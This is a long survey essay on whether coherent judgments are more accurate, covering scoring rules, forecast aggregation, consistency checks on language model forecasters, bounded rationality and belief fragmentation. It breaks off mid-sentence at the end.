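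Judgments can be evaluated by their coherence or by their correspondence, which is how well they fit the world. According to *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016), the psychologists Reid Hastie and Kenneth Rasinski drew this distinction in 1988, and Kenneth Hammond adopted it in 1996. Correspondence includes accuracy, but researchers also measure it by health, wealth or survival. One can check a single forecast of rain against the weather, but checking its coherence requires another judgment, such as the credence in no rain.

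Judgments can be coherent but inaccurate, or accurate but incoherent. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) uses the example of beliefs about AIDS. Someone with credence 0.01 that HIV causes AIDS and 0.99 that it does not is coherent but almost completely wrong. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and did not introduce a treatment programme in time, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone with credences of 0.999 and 0.01 in the same two claims is incoherent, because the credences add up to 1.009, but is nearly right. The Brier penalty is 1.96 for the coherent person and 0.0001 for the incoherent one.

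### The search for costs

Arkes and colleagues argue that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people. They reviewed 107 articles on money pumps and found no case in which someone was repeatedly exploited through cyclic preferences.

In a typical preference reversal, someone chooses lottery A over lottery B but would sell A for $3 and B for $5. A trader could sell this person B for $5, give them A in exchange for B, and buy A back for $3, making $2 each time. A review of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies found only four that tested whether reversals cost people money. In one experiment, the reversal rate fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds of such trading. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

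Finally, Arkes and colleagues asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events together could be more likely than one of them alone.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence could do harm despite the lack of evidence that it does. Hardly any of these articles measured harm. In the few experiments with trading, people could lose money until they changed their choices, so the results show that people learn to avoid an obvious loss. Outside the laboratory, the losses may be small, scattered and hard to trace to an inconsistency, which would make them harder to learn from.

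Arkes and colleagues also argue that coherence is often unattainable. Like Cherniak, they estimate how long it would take to compare every pair of a person's beliefs. They say that comparing 3,000 beliefs at one pair a second would take more than six years of eight-hour days, but it would take only 156 such days. The hardness results for SAT support their conclusion better than this estimate does.

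### A survey of economists

Berg and colleagues tested whether people with consistent beliefs are more accurate. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they surveyed 133 people, nearly all of them economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. The interviewer told them that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have prostate cancer. Respondents then estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. By Bayes' theorem, the first chance must be half the second.

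To measure accuracy, Berg and colleagues asked respondents to estimate an American man's lifetime risk of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, which is practically zero. The 24 respondents who satisfied Bayes' theorem exactly were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and the rest by a factor of about 2.5.

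The survey shows that people who answer one question consistently do not necessarily know more about another. It is weaker evidence on whether incoherent judgments are inaccurate, because Berg and colleagues deliberately measured consistency and accuracy on different questions. A respondent who noticed the ratio could be perfectly consistent without knowing anything about the test, for instance by answering 50% and 100%. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of one third with near certainty, but it could easily have missed a much weaker one.

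### Coherence as a requirement and as a warning

Some defenders of coherence reject outcomes as a test of rationality. The decision analysts John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa say it is a mistake to judge decisions by their consequences, because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. This is a good argument about a single decision, but it is less convincing about average results over thousands of decisions, where luck mostly evens out.

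According to Thorstad's *Accuracy and Coherence*, defenders of coherence consider it a fundamental requirement of rationality, while critics think it follows from other requirements, such as believing what the evidence supports. Thorstad argues that coherence can also conflict with accuracy for bounded agents.

Another reply is that incoherence is a sign of error. If an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, the evidence cannot support both. Coherence does not rule out error, however, as the AIDS example shows.

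Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, criticize early studies that found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy for using samples that were too small and measuring the two in incompatible ways. The accuracy score summed squared errors, while the coherence score let opposite errors cancel, so someone whose credences added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another could appear coherent. Later studies did find correlations. For example, superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, were also more coherent than other forecasters. But skill or effort may produce both accuracy and coherence, so these correlations do not show that making forecasters more coherent would improve their forecasts.

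### What correction guarantees

A theorem about proper scoring rules gives a firmer reason to correct incoherent credences. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that an agent expects to minimize by reporting its actual credence. Under the Brier score, which is proper, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same agent expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

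*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones lowers their total penalty in every possible world. This holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, if distance is measured in the way that matches the rule. For the Brier score, the penalty falls by at least the squared distance moved, as in the rain example. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that no weaker condition than that is enough.

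Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.95 that an athlete will win gold and 0.55 that she will win a medal of any kind. These credences are incoherent because winning gold means winning a medal. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 for both. The table shows the Brier penalties before and after this correction.

| Result | Penalty for "gold" | Penalty for "medal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.0025 → 0.0625 | 0.2025 → 0.0625 | 0.205 → 0.125 |
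| Silver or bronze | 0.9025 → 0.5625 | 0.2025 → 0.0625 | 1.105 → 0.625 |
| No medal | 0.9025 → 0.5625 | 0.3025 → 0.5625 | 1.205 → 1.125 |

The total falls by at least 0.08 whatever happens, but a single judgment can get worse. The original credence of 0.95 in gold was better than the corrected one if the athlete wins gold, and the original 0.55 for a medal was better if she wins nothing. The correction changes both credences because the conflict between them doesn't show which is wrong. Correction is therefore not guaranteed to help a forecaster who needs only one of the answers.

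### Correcting and weighting human forecasts

Organisations that combine many people's forecasts often take a simple average. If everyone is coherent and answers every question, the average is coherent too, but it may not be if some people skip questions. For example, if one forecaster gives rain 0.8 and no rain 0.2, and another gives rain 0.4 and skips no rain, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), by Predd and others, addressed this problem. According to Collins and colleagues, Predd and others improved group forecasts about sports and the economy by giving coherent forecasters more weight.

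One formula gives a forecaster at distance d from coherence a weight of e^(−βd), where a larger β penalizes incoherence more heavily. If β is 5, a person who gives credence 0.5 to each of four mutually exclusive possibilities gets 8% of a coherent forecaster's weight. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and others tested weighting on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than correction alone, and took about the same computing time.

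*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and others, 2013) reports experiments in which 58 students judged four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. The statements in one set were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. A student who knows the answer is coherent without trying, while one who guesses at each statement separately probably is not, so coherence can reveal who knows the answer.

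Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data along with experiments on 2,858 people who had to combine statistical evidence. Weighting people's judgments by coherence could improve accuracy in both kinds of task, but sometimes reduced it, especially when the weights strongly favoured the most coherent people. It also worked less well when the question format made coherence trivial. A person's coherence on one task was of limited use for predicting their accuracy on another, which is consistent with the survey of economists.

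Correction had a larger effect in an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, given the tribes' relative sizes and 12 facts about him, such as which languages he spoke. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their total averaged 1.54 among analysts who used whatever approach they liked and 1.77 among those who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach to reduce bias. The analysts' probabilities differed from the Bayesian answers by 0.23 on average. Moving each analyst's probabilities to the nearest coherent set reduced this error to 0.15, and averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09.

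These gains had little to do with the analysts' insight. Correcting randomly chosen probabilities reduced their average error from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the analysts' answers. The Bayesian answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 0.135, lower than the corrected analysts managed individually. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have given an error of 0.095, almost as low as that of all 50 analysts' combined judgment. Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

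The theorem did not guarantee even the improvement from correction, because the experiment measured absolute error, which correction can increase. Suppose a forecaster overestimates one of three exclusive possibilities by 0.3 and gets the other two exactly right. Correction lowers each estimate by 0.1, which raises the total absolute error from 0.3 to 0.4.

### Pricing the inconsistencies of language models

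Coherence would be especially useful as a sign of accuracy for forecasts about the distant future, which nobody can score yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten kinds of check. In the negation check, for example, a model gives the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the probability that it will not.

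To compare violations of different checks, Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as market prices and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee. If the trader moves the price of a true statement from p to q, the profit is log q − log p. With prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the trader does best by moving them to about 0.55 and 0.45, which guarantees a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a violation as a failure if the profit is at least this large. The measure penalizes the same discrepancy more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but allow a profit of about 0.06.

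Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Across the models tested, those with larger violations also tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. It varied greatly between checks:

| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
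|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38), so the consistency checks as a whole predicted accuracy only slightly better than a test unrelated to forecasting. The sample was small, with at most 15 combinations of model and prompting method.

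### Enforcing consistency on a model

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects its own answers. For each question, it generates related ones, asks the model about them, and replaces the original answer with the price that the trader would set. Running the procedure again on the corrected answers adds another layer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four layers, or after four successive corrections for expected evidence. The expected evidence check requires a probability to equal the average of what it would be if some other event did or did not happen, weighted by the chance of each. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

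| Check enforced | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Same question in different words | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Both of these | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the check it enforced. Enforcing negation cut the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004 but made the model less consistent overall and less accurate. Two of the other corrections improved accuracy slightly. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistency does not reliably improve forecasts.

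This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues. Correction guarantees a better total score for a group of related answers, but this forecaster keeps only the answer to the original question. If the model is worse at answering negated questions, combining its answers can make a good forecast worse. A model with no relevant knowledge can also pass several of the checks by giving every event a probability of 50%.

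Enforcing all ten checks would take 49 language model calls per question for one layer. Each further layer multiplies the number of calls by 49, so four layers would take about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, even with a small, cheap model, one layer would cost about $0.02 per question and four would cost about $2,500, so they tested only a few of the checks.

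## Strategies that perform better by being less coherent

An agent can be coherent with little computation if it doesn't have to choose well. For example, a shopper who always buys the cheapest item never has cyclic preferences. Being coherent while also judging and choosing well is much harder, and an agent without enough computation for both may do better by giving up some coherence.

### Three cars

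Thorstad illustrates this in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* with a buyer choosing between cars that have automatic transmissions. The buyer compares prices first and looks at safety ratings only if the prices are equal. This rule, called lexicographic choice, is always transitive, but the buyer will accept a terrible safety rating to save a dollar.

Semilexicographic choice improves on lexicographic choice by ignoring small differences. For example, the buyer might ignore price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star.

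| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer picks A over B because their prices are close and A is safer, and picks B over C for the same reason. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer picks C over A, which completes a cycle.

Whether the semilexicographic rule is better depends on how much the buyer values safety. Suppose each star is worth $1,000. The lexicographic rule then loses $1,100 by picking B over A, $700 by picking C over B and $1,800 by picking C over A. The semilexicographic rule makes only the last of these mistakes, so it loses $1,800 instead of $3,600. If a star were worth less than $400, the coherent rule would do better on these cars. Thorstad reports that the semilexicographic rule is widely thought to improve decisions, but does not measure the gain.

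The buyer could avoid both the cycle and the mistakes by subtracting $1,000 per star from each price and choosing the lowest result. This is easy with three cars and two features, but with 50 cars and 20 features the buyer would have to look up 1,000 facts and decide how much each feature is worth. The semilexicographic rule can often stop after one or two features.

The same thing happens with judgments of fact. Suppose an agent judges which of two cities is larger by going through a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, starting with the most reliable. If it stops at the first clue that favours one city, its judgments are transitive, but a single misleading clue can determine its answer. It could instead wait until one city is two clues ahead. In Thorstad's example with five clues, this more careful agent judges A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. The first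 two clues favour C over A, so the agent stops before seeing that the other three favour A.

### Two sources of the tradeoff

Strategic variety is one of two general causes Thorstad gives for the tradeoff. No simple rule works well everywhere, so an agent with several rules is more likely to have one that suits the situation. But different rules can give different answers to the same problem.

Suppose a shopper carefully compares two cereals, picks the muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit while its boxes gradually shrink and its price rises. After some months the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. Someone who decided afresh each week by quality alone would never reverse a choice like this, but would also keep buying the muesli after it became the worse deal.

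The other cause is cognitive complexity. An agent with more information than it can consider has to choose which of it to use for each decision, so it may judge the same option on different grounds at different times. The car buyer considers safety when comparing B with A or C, but not when comparing A with C. An agent also has to ration its most demanding methods of reasoning, as the cereal buyer does.

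Thorstad adds that researchers have documented less incoherence in other animals than in people, and no credible cases in plants. This evidence is weaker because people can answer many more kinds of questions and so have more chances to contradict themselves.

### When expected utility maximization is tractable

Thorstad argues from examples, while Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves general results about agents that make many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing assets or a shopper choosing groceries. Fifty decisions with two options each involve only 100 options in total, but there are about 10¹⁵ ways to combine them.

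Camara's tractability axiom requires that some algorithm produce the agent's choice from every menu in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. The axiom limits how choices vary across menus but doesn't restrict the choice from any single menu, since an agent could memorize the best answer to that one. Camara calls choices rational if they maximize expected utility for some continuous utility function, even if that function doesn't reflect what the agent cares about.

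The first theorem covers symmetric choices, where it does not matter which decision produces an outcome. For example, an investor may not care which asset a dollar comes from. If P differs from NP, an agent whose choices are symmetric, rational and tractable must have a utility function that is a sum of terms, one for each decision. Such an agent behaves as if it made each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An investor who cares only about total income must therefore be indifferent to risk to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

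Bracketing, or considering each choice separately, can be a poor way to decide. Suppose someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. They can get an apple and an orange depending on a single coin flip, and for each fruit they choose whether to get it on heads or on tails. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees them something to eat. A person who considers each fruit separately sees no difference between heads and tails, so they may choose the same side for both and get two pieces of fruit half the time and none the other half.

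Camara uses the same preferences to show why considering the decisions together is hard. Given any set of clauses with two literals each, Camara turns each basic sentence into a decision between "true" and "false", and each clause into an equally likely state of the world. An option gives the agent one piece of fruit in every state whose clause it makes true. The agent has something to eat in exactly the states whose clauses are true, so it maximizes expected utility by making as many clauses true as possible, which is the NP-hard MAXSAT problem. Camara gives a similar translation for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of separate terms.

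Without symmetry, a tractable agent has more freedom. For example, someone could work out which products to buy for each city they might live in, considering each product separately, and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. It is fast as long as the decisions are not too interconnected, which Camara measures by the Hadwiger number. Two decisions are linked if the value of an option in one depends on the choice in the other. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of groups, formed by merging linked decisions, that can all have direct links to one another. It is 2 in the city example, however many products there are. When an agent can choose each option independently, Camara shows that it can maximize expected utility in polynomial time if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Camara also proves the converse, that no other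 utility functions are tractable.

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman show that every consistent record of purchases fits some tractable utility function. This is compatible with Camara's result because their consumer has to match only a finite record, while Camara's agent has to choose from every possible menu, including menus of risky options.

### Doing better by violating the axioms

Suppose an investor values total income at its square root, so $4 is worth only twice as much as $1. Before someone draws one of 100 numbered balls, the investor makes 98 choices. The first is between getting $1 if ball 1 comes up and getting $1 if ball 99 or ball 100 does. The second replaces ball 1 with ball 2, and so on up to ball 98.

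An investor who considers each choice separately always takes the option with two balls, because it is twice as likely to pay. This gives a 2% chance of $98, with an expected utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

A greedy investor makes the choices in order, each time taking the option that adds most to expected value, given the choices already made and assuming that later ones will pay nothing. The investor first takes the option with two balls. At the second choice, that option would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while ball 2 would add 0.01, so the investor takes the single ball from then on. This gives a 99% chance of $1 and an expected value of 0.99, the highest possible.

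Camara proves that for many objectives, including this one, the share of the best possible value that any tractable agent satisfying the expected utility axioms can guarantee on menus like this falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The greedy rule always gets at least half of the best possible value if more is never worse and returns diminish. Camara calls this conflict a choice trilemma, because an agent with such an objective can have any two of rationality, tractability and approximate optimality, but not all three.

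The greedy rule violates the axioms because it treats earlier decisions as infinitely more important than later ones. This incoherence is fairly mild and involves no cycle. An agent can also run both a coherent rule and the greedy rule on the same menu and take whichever result has the higher expected value. When it can choose each option independently, this agent never does worse than the coherent rule and sometimes does much better. But it may choose A over B from one menu and B over A from another, which violates a basic consistency condition on choice.

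Camara's results depend on different complexity assumptions:

| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing for symmetric choices | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Only a logarithmic Hadwiger number is tractable | Nonuniform Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |
| Choice trilemma | NP ⊄ P/poly | Open |

The last assumption, NP ⊄ P/poly, means that SAT has no polynomial-time method even if the agent gets a hint of moderate length for each size of problem. The nonuniform Exponential Time Hypothesis allows the same hints but also rules out methods much slower than polynomial time. It is stronger than the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of October 2026 disproves it too. A weaker result in Camara's paper assumes only NP ⊄ P/poly and implies that maximizing expected utility is intractable if the Hadwiger number grows as fast as some fixed power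 of the number of decisions, such as its square root. The printed proof of the trilemma cites the stronger theorem at one step, but the weaker result appears to be enough.

One objection to using complexity theory in this way is that people are not Turing machines, the idealized computers that the theory describes. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that the results require only that people cannot quickly solve problems that appear to be hard for any computer.

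The other objection is that hardness results concern the worst case. Suppose a method takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. An agent could stop after a minute and, if it has no answer, pick something reasonable. Camara agrees that this may be sensible, but points out that the standard definition of rationality requires maximizing expected utility on every menu, and this agent no longer does. That is a good defence of the theorems, but it also shows that they imply little about ordinary decisions, because an agent could violate the axioms on 1% of menus, lose almost nothing and still be tractable.

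*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Camara's results to argue that maximizing expected utility is not always a rational use of an AI system's limited resources.

### Noise and mental samples

Incoherent rules can also protect an agent from noise in its own calculations. In 2016 Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues studied how people decide which of two streams of values, such as the heights of two series of bars, is larger on average. They found that people give less weight to whichever value is lower at each moment, a policy they called selective integration.

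In the strategy's extreme form, the agent compares two options one value at a time and ignores the lower value in each pair. Suppose option A has values 1, 2, 3, option B has 2, 3, 1 and option C has 3, 1, 2. Each option's values add up to 6. When the agent compares A with B, it counts only A's last value, which is 3, and B's first two, which total 5, so it picks B. By the same method it picks C over B and A over C.

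Selective integration helps when noise enters late, after the agent has compared the values. If one option has the values 6, 4, 5 and the other has 5, 3, 6, the true totals are 15 and 14, but counting only the larger value in each pair gives 10 and 6. If late noise shifts the difference between the totals by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, an agent that adds up every value picks the better option 69% of the time, and a selective agent does so 98% of the time. Selective integration can also favor the worse option. With 7, 3, 3 against 3, 4, 4, the true totals are 13 and 11, but the selective agent gets 7 and 8. Without late noise, adding up every value would be the better method. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration, which suggests that it is an adaptation to noise.

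Sampling models explain incoherent credences in a similar way. In these models, a person estimates how likely an event is by imagining or remembering a few cases and counting how often the event happens in them. In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues found that when each sample takes time, it is often best to draw very few, sometimes only one.

Suppose an agent bets on one of two outcomes, winning $1 if right and losing $1 if wrong, and the probability of the first outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that knew this probability would win 75% of its bets. An agent that bets on the outcome of a single sample wins 67%, and one that follows the majority of three samples wins 70%. If each sample takes one second and placing a bet takes four, the agent earns $240 an hour with one sample per bet and about $206 with three.

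An agent that estimates probabilities from few samples will often be incoherent. If it draws ten samples to judge the chance of rain and another ten to judge the chance of no rain, it can easily arrive at 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1. When the true probability is near one half, it would need about 5,000 samples for each question to reduce the typical error in the total to 0.01. The agent could avoid the problem by subtracting its first answer from 1, but only if it remembers that answer and notices that the questions are related.

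In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that people also adjust for having few samples by moving their estimates towards 0.5. One such adjustment adds an imaginary "yes" and an imaginary "no" to the count for each estimate. Suppose three runners are equally likely to win a race and an agent imagines the race four times. The runners' shares of wins add up to 1, but the adjusted estimates always add up to 7/6. The adjustment still halves each estimate's average squared distance from the true probability, from 0.056 to 0.028.

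### Is the incoherence real, and is it useful?

The cereal buyer's choices might reflect a change of preference rather than incoherence. Thorstad replies that neither the buyer's tastes nor the cereals have changed since the week before. The only new fact may be that enough time has passed to compare the cereals again. This reply is not decisive, because a habitual purchase may not express a preference at all. The car example avoids this difficulty, since the car buyer could make all three comparisons within a minute and still produce a cycle.

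A more serious objection is that incoherence is only a by-product. In the race example, the adjustment makes the estimates more accurate, but the incoherence it causes does not help. Subtracting 1/18 from each estimate would make the total 1 again and lower the average squared error further, from 0.028 to 0.025. This is expected from the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy.

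Thorstad accepts the theorem but argues that the tradeoff arises in the processes that produce beliefs. To have coherent credences, an agent may need to form them in a different way, which may be less accurate or take more effort. The objection is therefore right that incoherence has no value of its own in these cases. An agent should remove it whenever doing so takes little effort and preserves the benefits of the process.

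Incoherence can be the best available option when an agent cannot correct one of its attitudes. In *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, Daoust imagines an agent, Anna, who knows that the objective probability of a claim is 0.6 but cannot lower her credence in it below 0.8. She can freely choose her credence in its negation. The coherent choice, 0.2, gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.56 because it repeats the error in her first credence, while 0.4 gives 0.52. The nearest coherent credences to 0.8 and 0.4 are 0.7 and 0.3, which would be better still, but Anna cannot adopt them.

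Daoust uses the example against the philosopher Alex Worsnip, who argues that people should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate. If Anna followed this advice, she would rule out her best option. The example assumes that Anna knows which credence is wrong but can't change it. This is unusual, though someone who knows that flying is safe and still expects a crash may be in a similar position.

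### Rational processes and irrational results

If an incoherent choice comes from the best process an agent can use, it is unclear whether the choice is rational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality. For example, someone might book the first hotel they find that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. This saves time and usually works well. But the person may reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for $149, a choice they would probably reverse if they compared the two.

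The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, avoided the paradox by calling behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so by his definition booking the worse hotel is rational.

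Thorstad objects that Simon's view does not distinguish between evaluating a process and evaluating its result. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Relying on quick answers may be a good policy even though some mistakes will get through, because checking every answer would take too much effort. It does not follow that "10 cents" is a rational answer.

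Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, evaluates reasoning processes separately from the attitudes they produce. An incoherent belief may be irrational even if the person reasoned as well as they could and avoiding the belief would have wasted effort. This view is more convincing than Simon's because an observer can point out the mistake without recommending a different process.

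The other paradox concerns how an agent chooses its decision process. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can first decide how to make that decision, and before that decide how to choose a method, and so on without end. Some economists have tried to solve the problem at the limit of this series. Thorstad doubts that the limit is very relevant to a bounded agent, because the effort of thinking through each further level grows rapidly and each level soon adds very little.

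## Keeping beliefs in separate compartments

An agent can also save computation by storing its beliefs in compartments and using only some of them at a time. It keeps the beliefs within each compartment consistent but does not compare them with beliefs in other compartments. Philosophers call this arrangement fragmentation.

Suppose an agent's beliefs involve 60 basic sentences. A truth table for all of them has 2⁶⁰ lines, or about 10¹⁸. If the agent divides its beliefs into six compartments that involve ten sentences each, it needs only six tables of 1,024 lines, or 6,144 lines. Checking the compartments separately misses no inconsistency if they have no basic sentences in common, but beliefs in compartments that share sentences can conflict with each other.

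For example, an agent might believe that exactly one of Ann and Bob went to a party, exactly one of Bob and Carl went, and exactly one of Ann and Carl went. Any two of these beliefs can be true together. The first two are true if Ann and Carl went and Bob stayed home. But all three cannot be true, because at least two of the three people must have made the same choice. If each belief is in a different compartment, the agent will miss the conflict if it compares only two compartments at a time. The table shows how the work grows as the agent compares more of its six compartments at once.

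| Compartments compared at once | Lines to check, at most | Time at a billion lines a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,144 | 6 microseconds |
| 2 | 16 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 21 billion | 21 seconds |
| 4 | 16 trillion | 4.6 hours |
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 78 days |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

### Why memory needs compartments

Cherniak, who argued that ideal consistency is infeasible, thinks human memory has to keep beliefs in separate compartments. Short-term memory holds about six items, and each fades within half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but a belief stored there has almost no effect until the person recalls it. People can draw a conclusion from two beliefs, or notice that they conflict, only when both are in short-term memory.

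A person has to recall the right beliefs in time, and sorting them by subject shortens the search. Suppose someone sorted the 2.3 million items that Cherniak attributes to an adult mind into about 1,500 compartments of about 1,500 items each. Searching a list of the compartments and then one compartment would mean looking at about 3,000 entries. Larger compartments would take longer to search, but smaller ones would make the person more likely to look in the wrong one.

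This arrangement leads to predictable lapses. Cherniak imagines a man called Smith, who knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, but holds the match near a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. Smith needs light, so he recalls what he knows about sources of light and not about sources of ignition. In a real case, at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. They seem to have filed the first fact under contamination and the second under theory, and did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

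Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality", but only a moderate amount. A mind divided into too many small compartments becomes a set of unrelated fragments, while one divided into a few large compartments sealed off from each other resembles several people.

Cherniak also uses compartments to defend the belief that some of one's beliefs are false. Adding it to a set of beliefs guarantees that the set is inconsistent. That would be absurd for someone with only two beliefs, but he thinks a person loses little by adding this one, because a person's belief set is so large and divided that it is very probably inconsistent already. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues instead that the rational beliefs in such cases are not inconsistent.

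### Divided belief states

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis (1982) recalls that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these claims, but not all three together. One fragment of his beliefs contained the first and third, another contained the second and third, and he relied on them in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast-southwest.

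On Lewis's account, a person believes whatever at least one fragment implies. Someone can therefore believe two things without believing that both are true. Inferring from a single belief is safe, but combining beliefs from different fragments may lead to a conclusion that no fragment implies. Keeping the fragments separate stops a contradiction from spreading without changing the rules of logic.

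Robert Stalnaker used divided belief states in 1984 to explain how people can learn from deduction. In his theory, a belief state is the set of possible worlds that the agent has not ruled out. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them, which seems to leave it nothing to learn from deduction. But suppose the agent has two belief states. One excludes the worlds where the train is on time, and the other excludes those where it is late and Ann still makes the meeting. Each state still includes some worlds where Ann makes the meeting, so the agent must combine the two states to conclude that she misses it.

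### Information that is available for some purposes

A telephone book sorted by number contains the same listings as one sorted by name, but it makes different information easy to look up. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that memory works similarly. They describe a man who can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but cannot remember her name when asked who lives there. Most people asked for an English word ending in "mt" have to search for one, even though they know how to spell "dreamt".

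Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists kinds of situation and the information available in each. One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men from police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless man. Her access table distinguishes her from a witness who does the reverse, because it shows which description guides her in each task. Saying that she believes both descriptions, or that she is unsure, would not distinguish the two witnesses.

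Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* extends the idea to decisions. An agent has a separate set of credences for each kind of choice and maximizes expected utility using the set for the choice it faces. Under a local coherence condition, successive batches of obvious logical facts become available to the agent as its attention shifts.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek objects that fragmentation allows too much. If someone can believe a claim in one fragment and its negation in another, then we can infer nothing about their beliefs in the second from their beliefs in the first. One could require each pair of fragments to be consistent, but Hoek sees no principled reason to stop at pairs, and asks how separate fragments would stay consistent.

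Hoek's alternative treats each belief as an answer to a question. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer, and a large question can contain smaller ones. For example, "What is the date?" contains "What month is it?". An agent is minimally rational if it meets two conditions:

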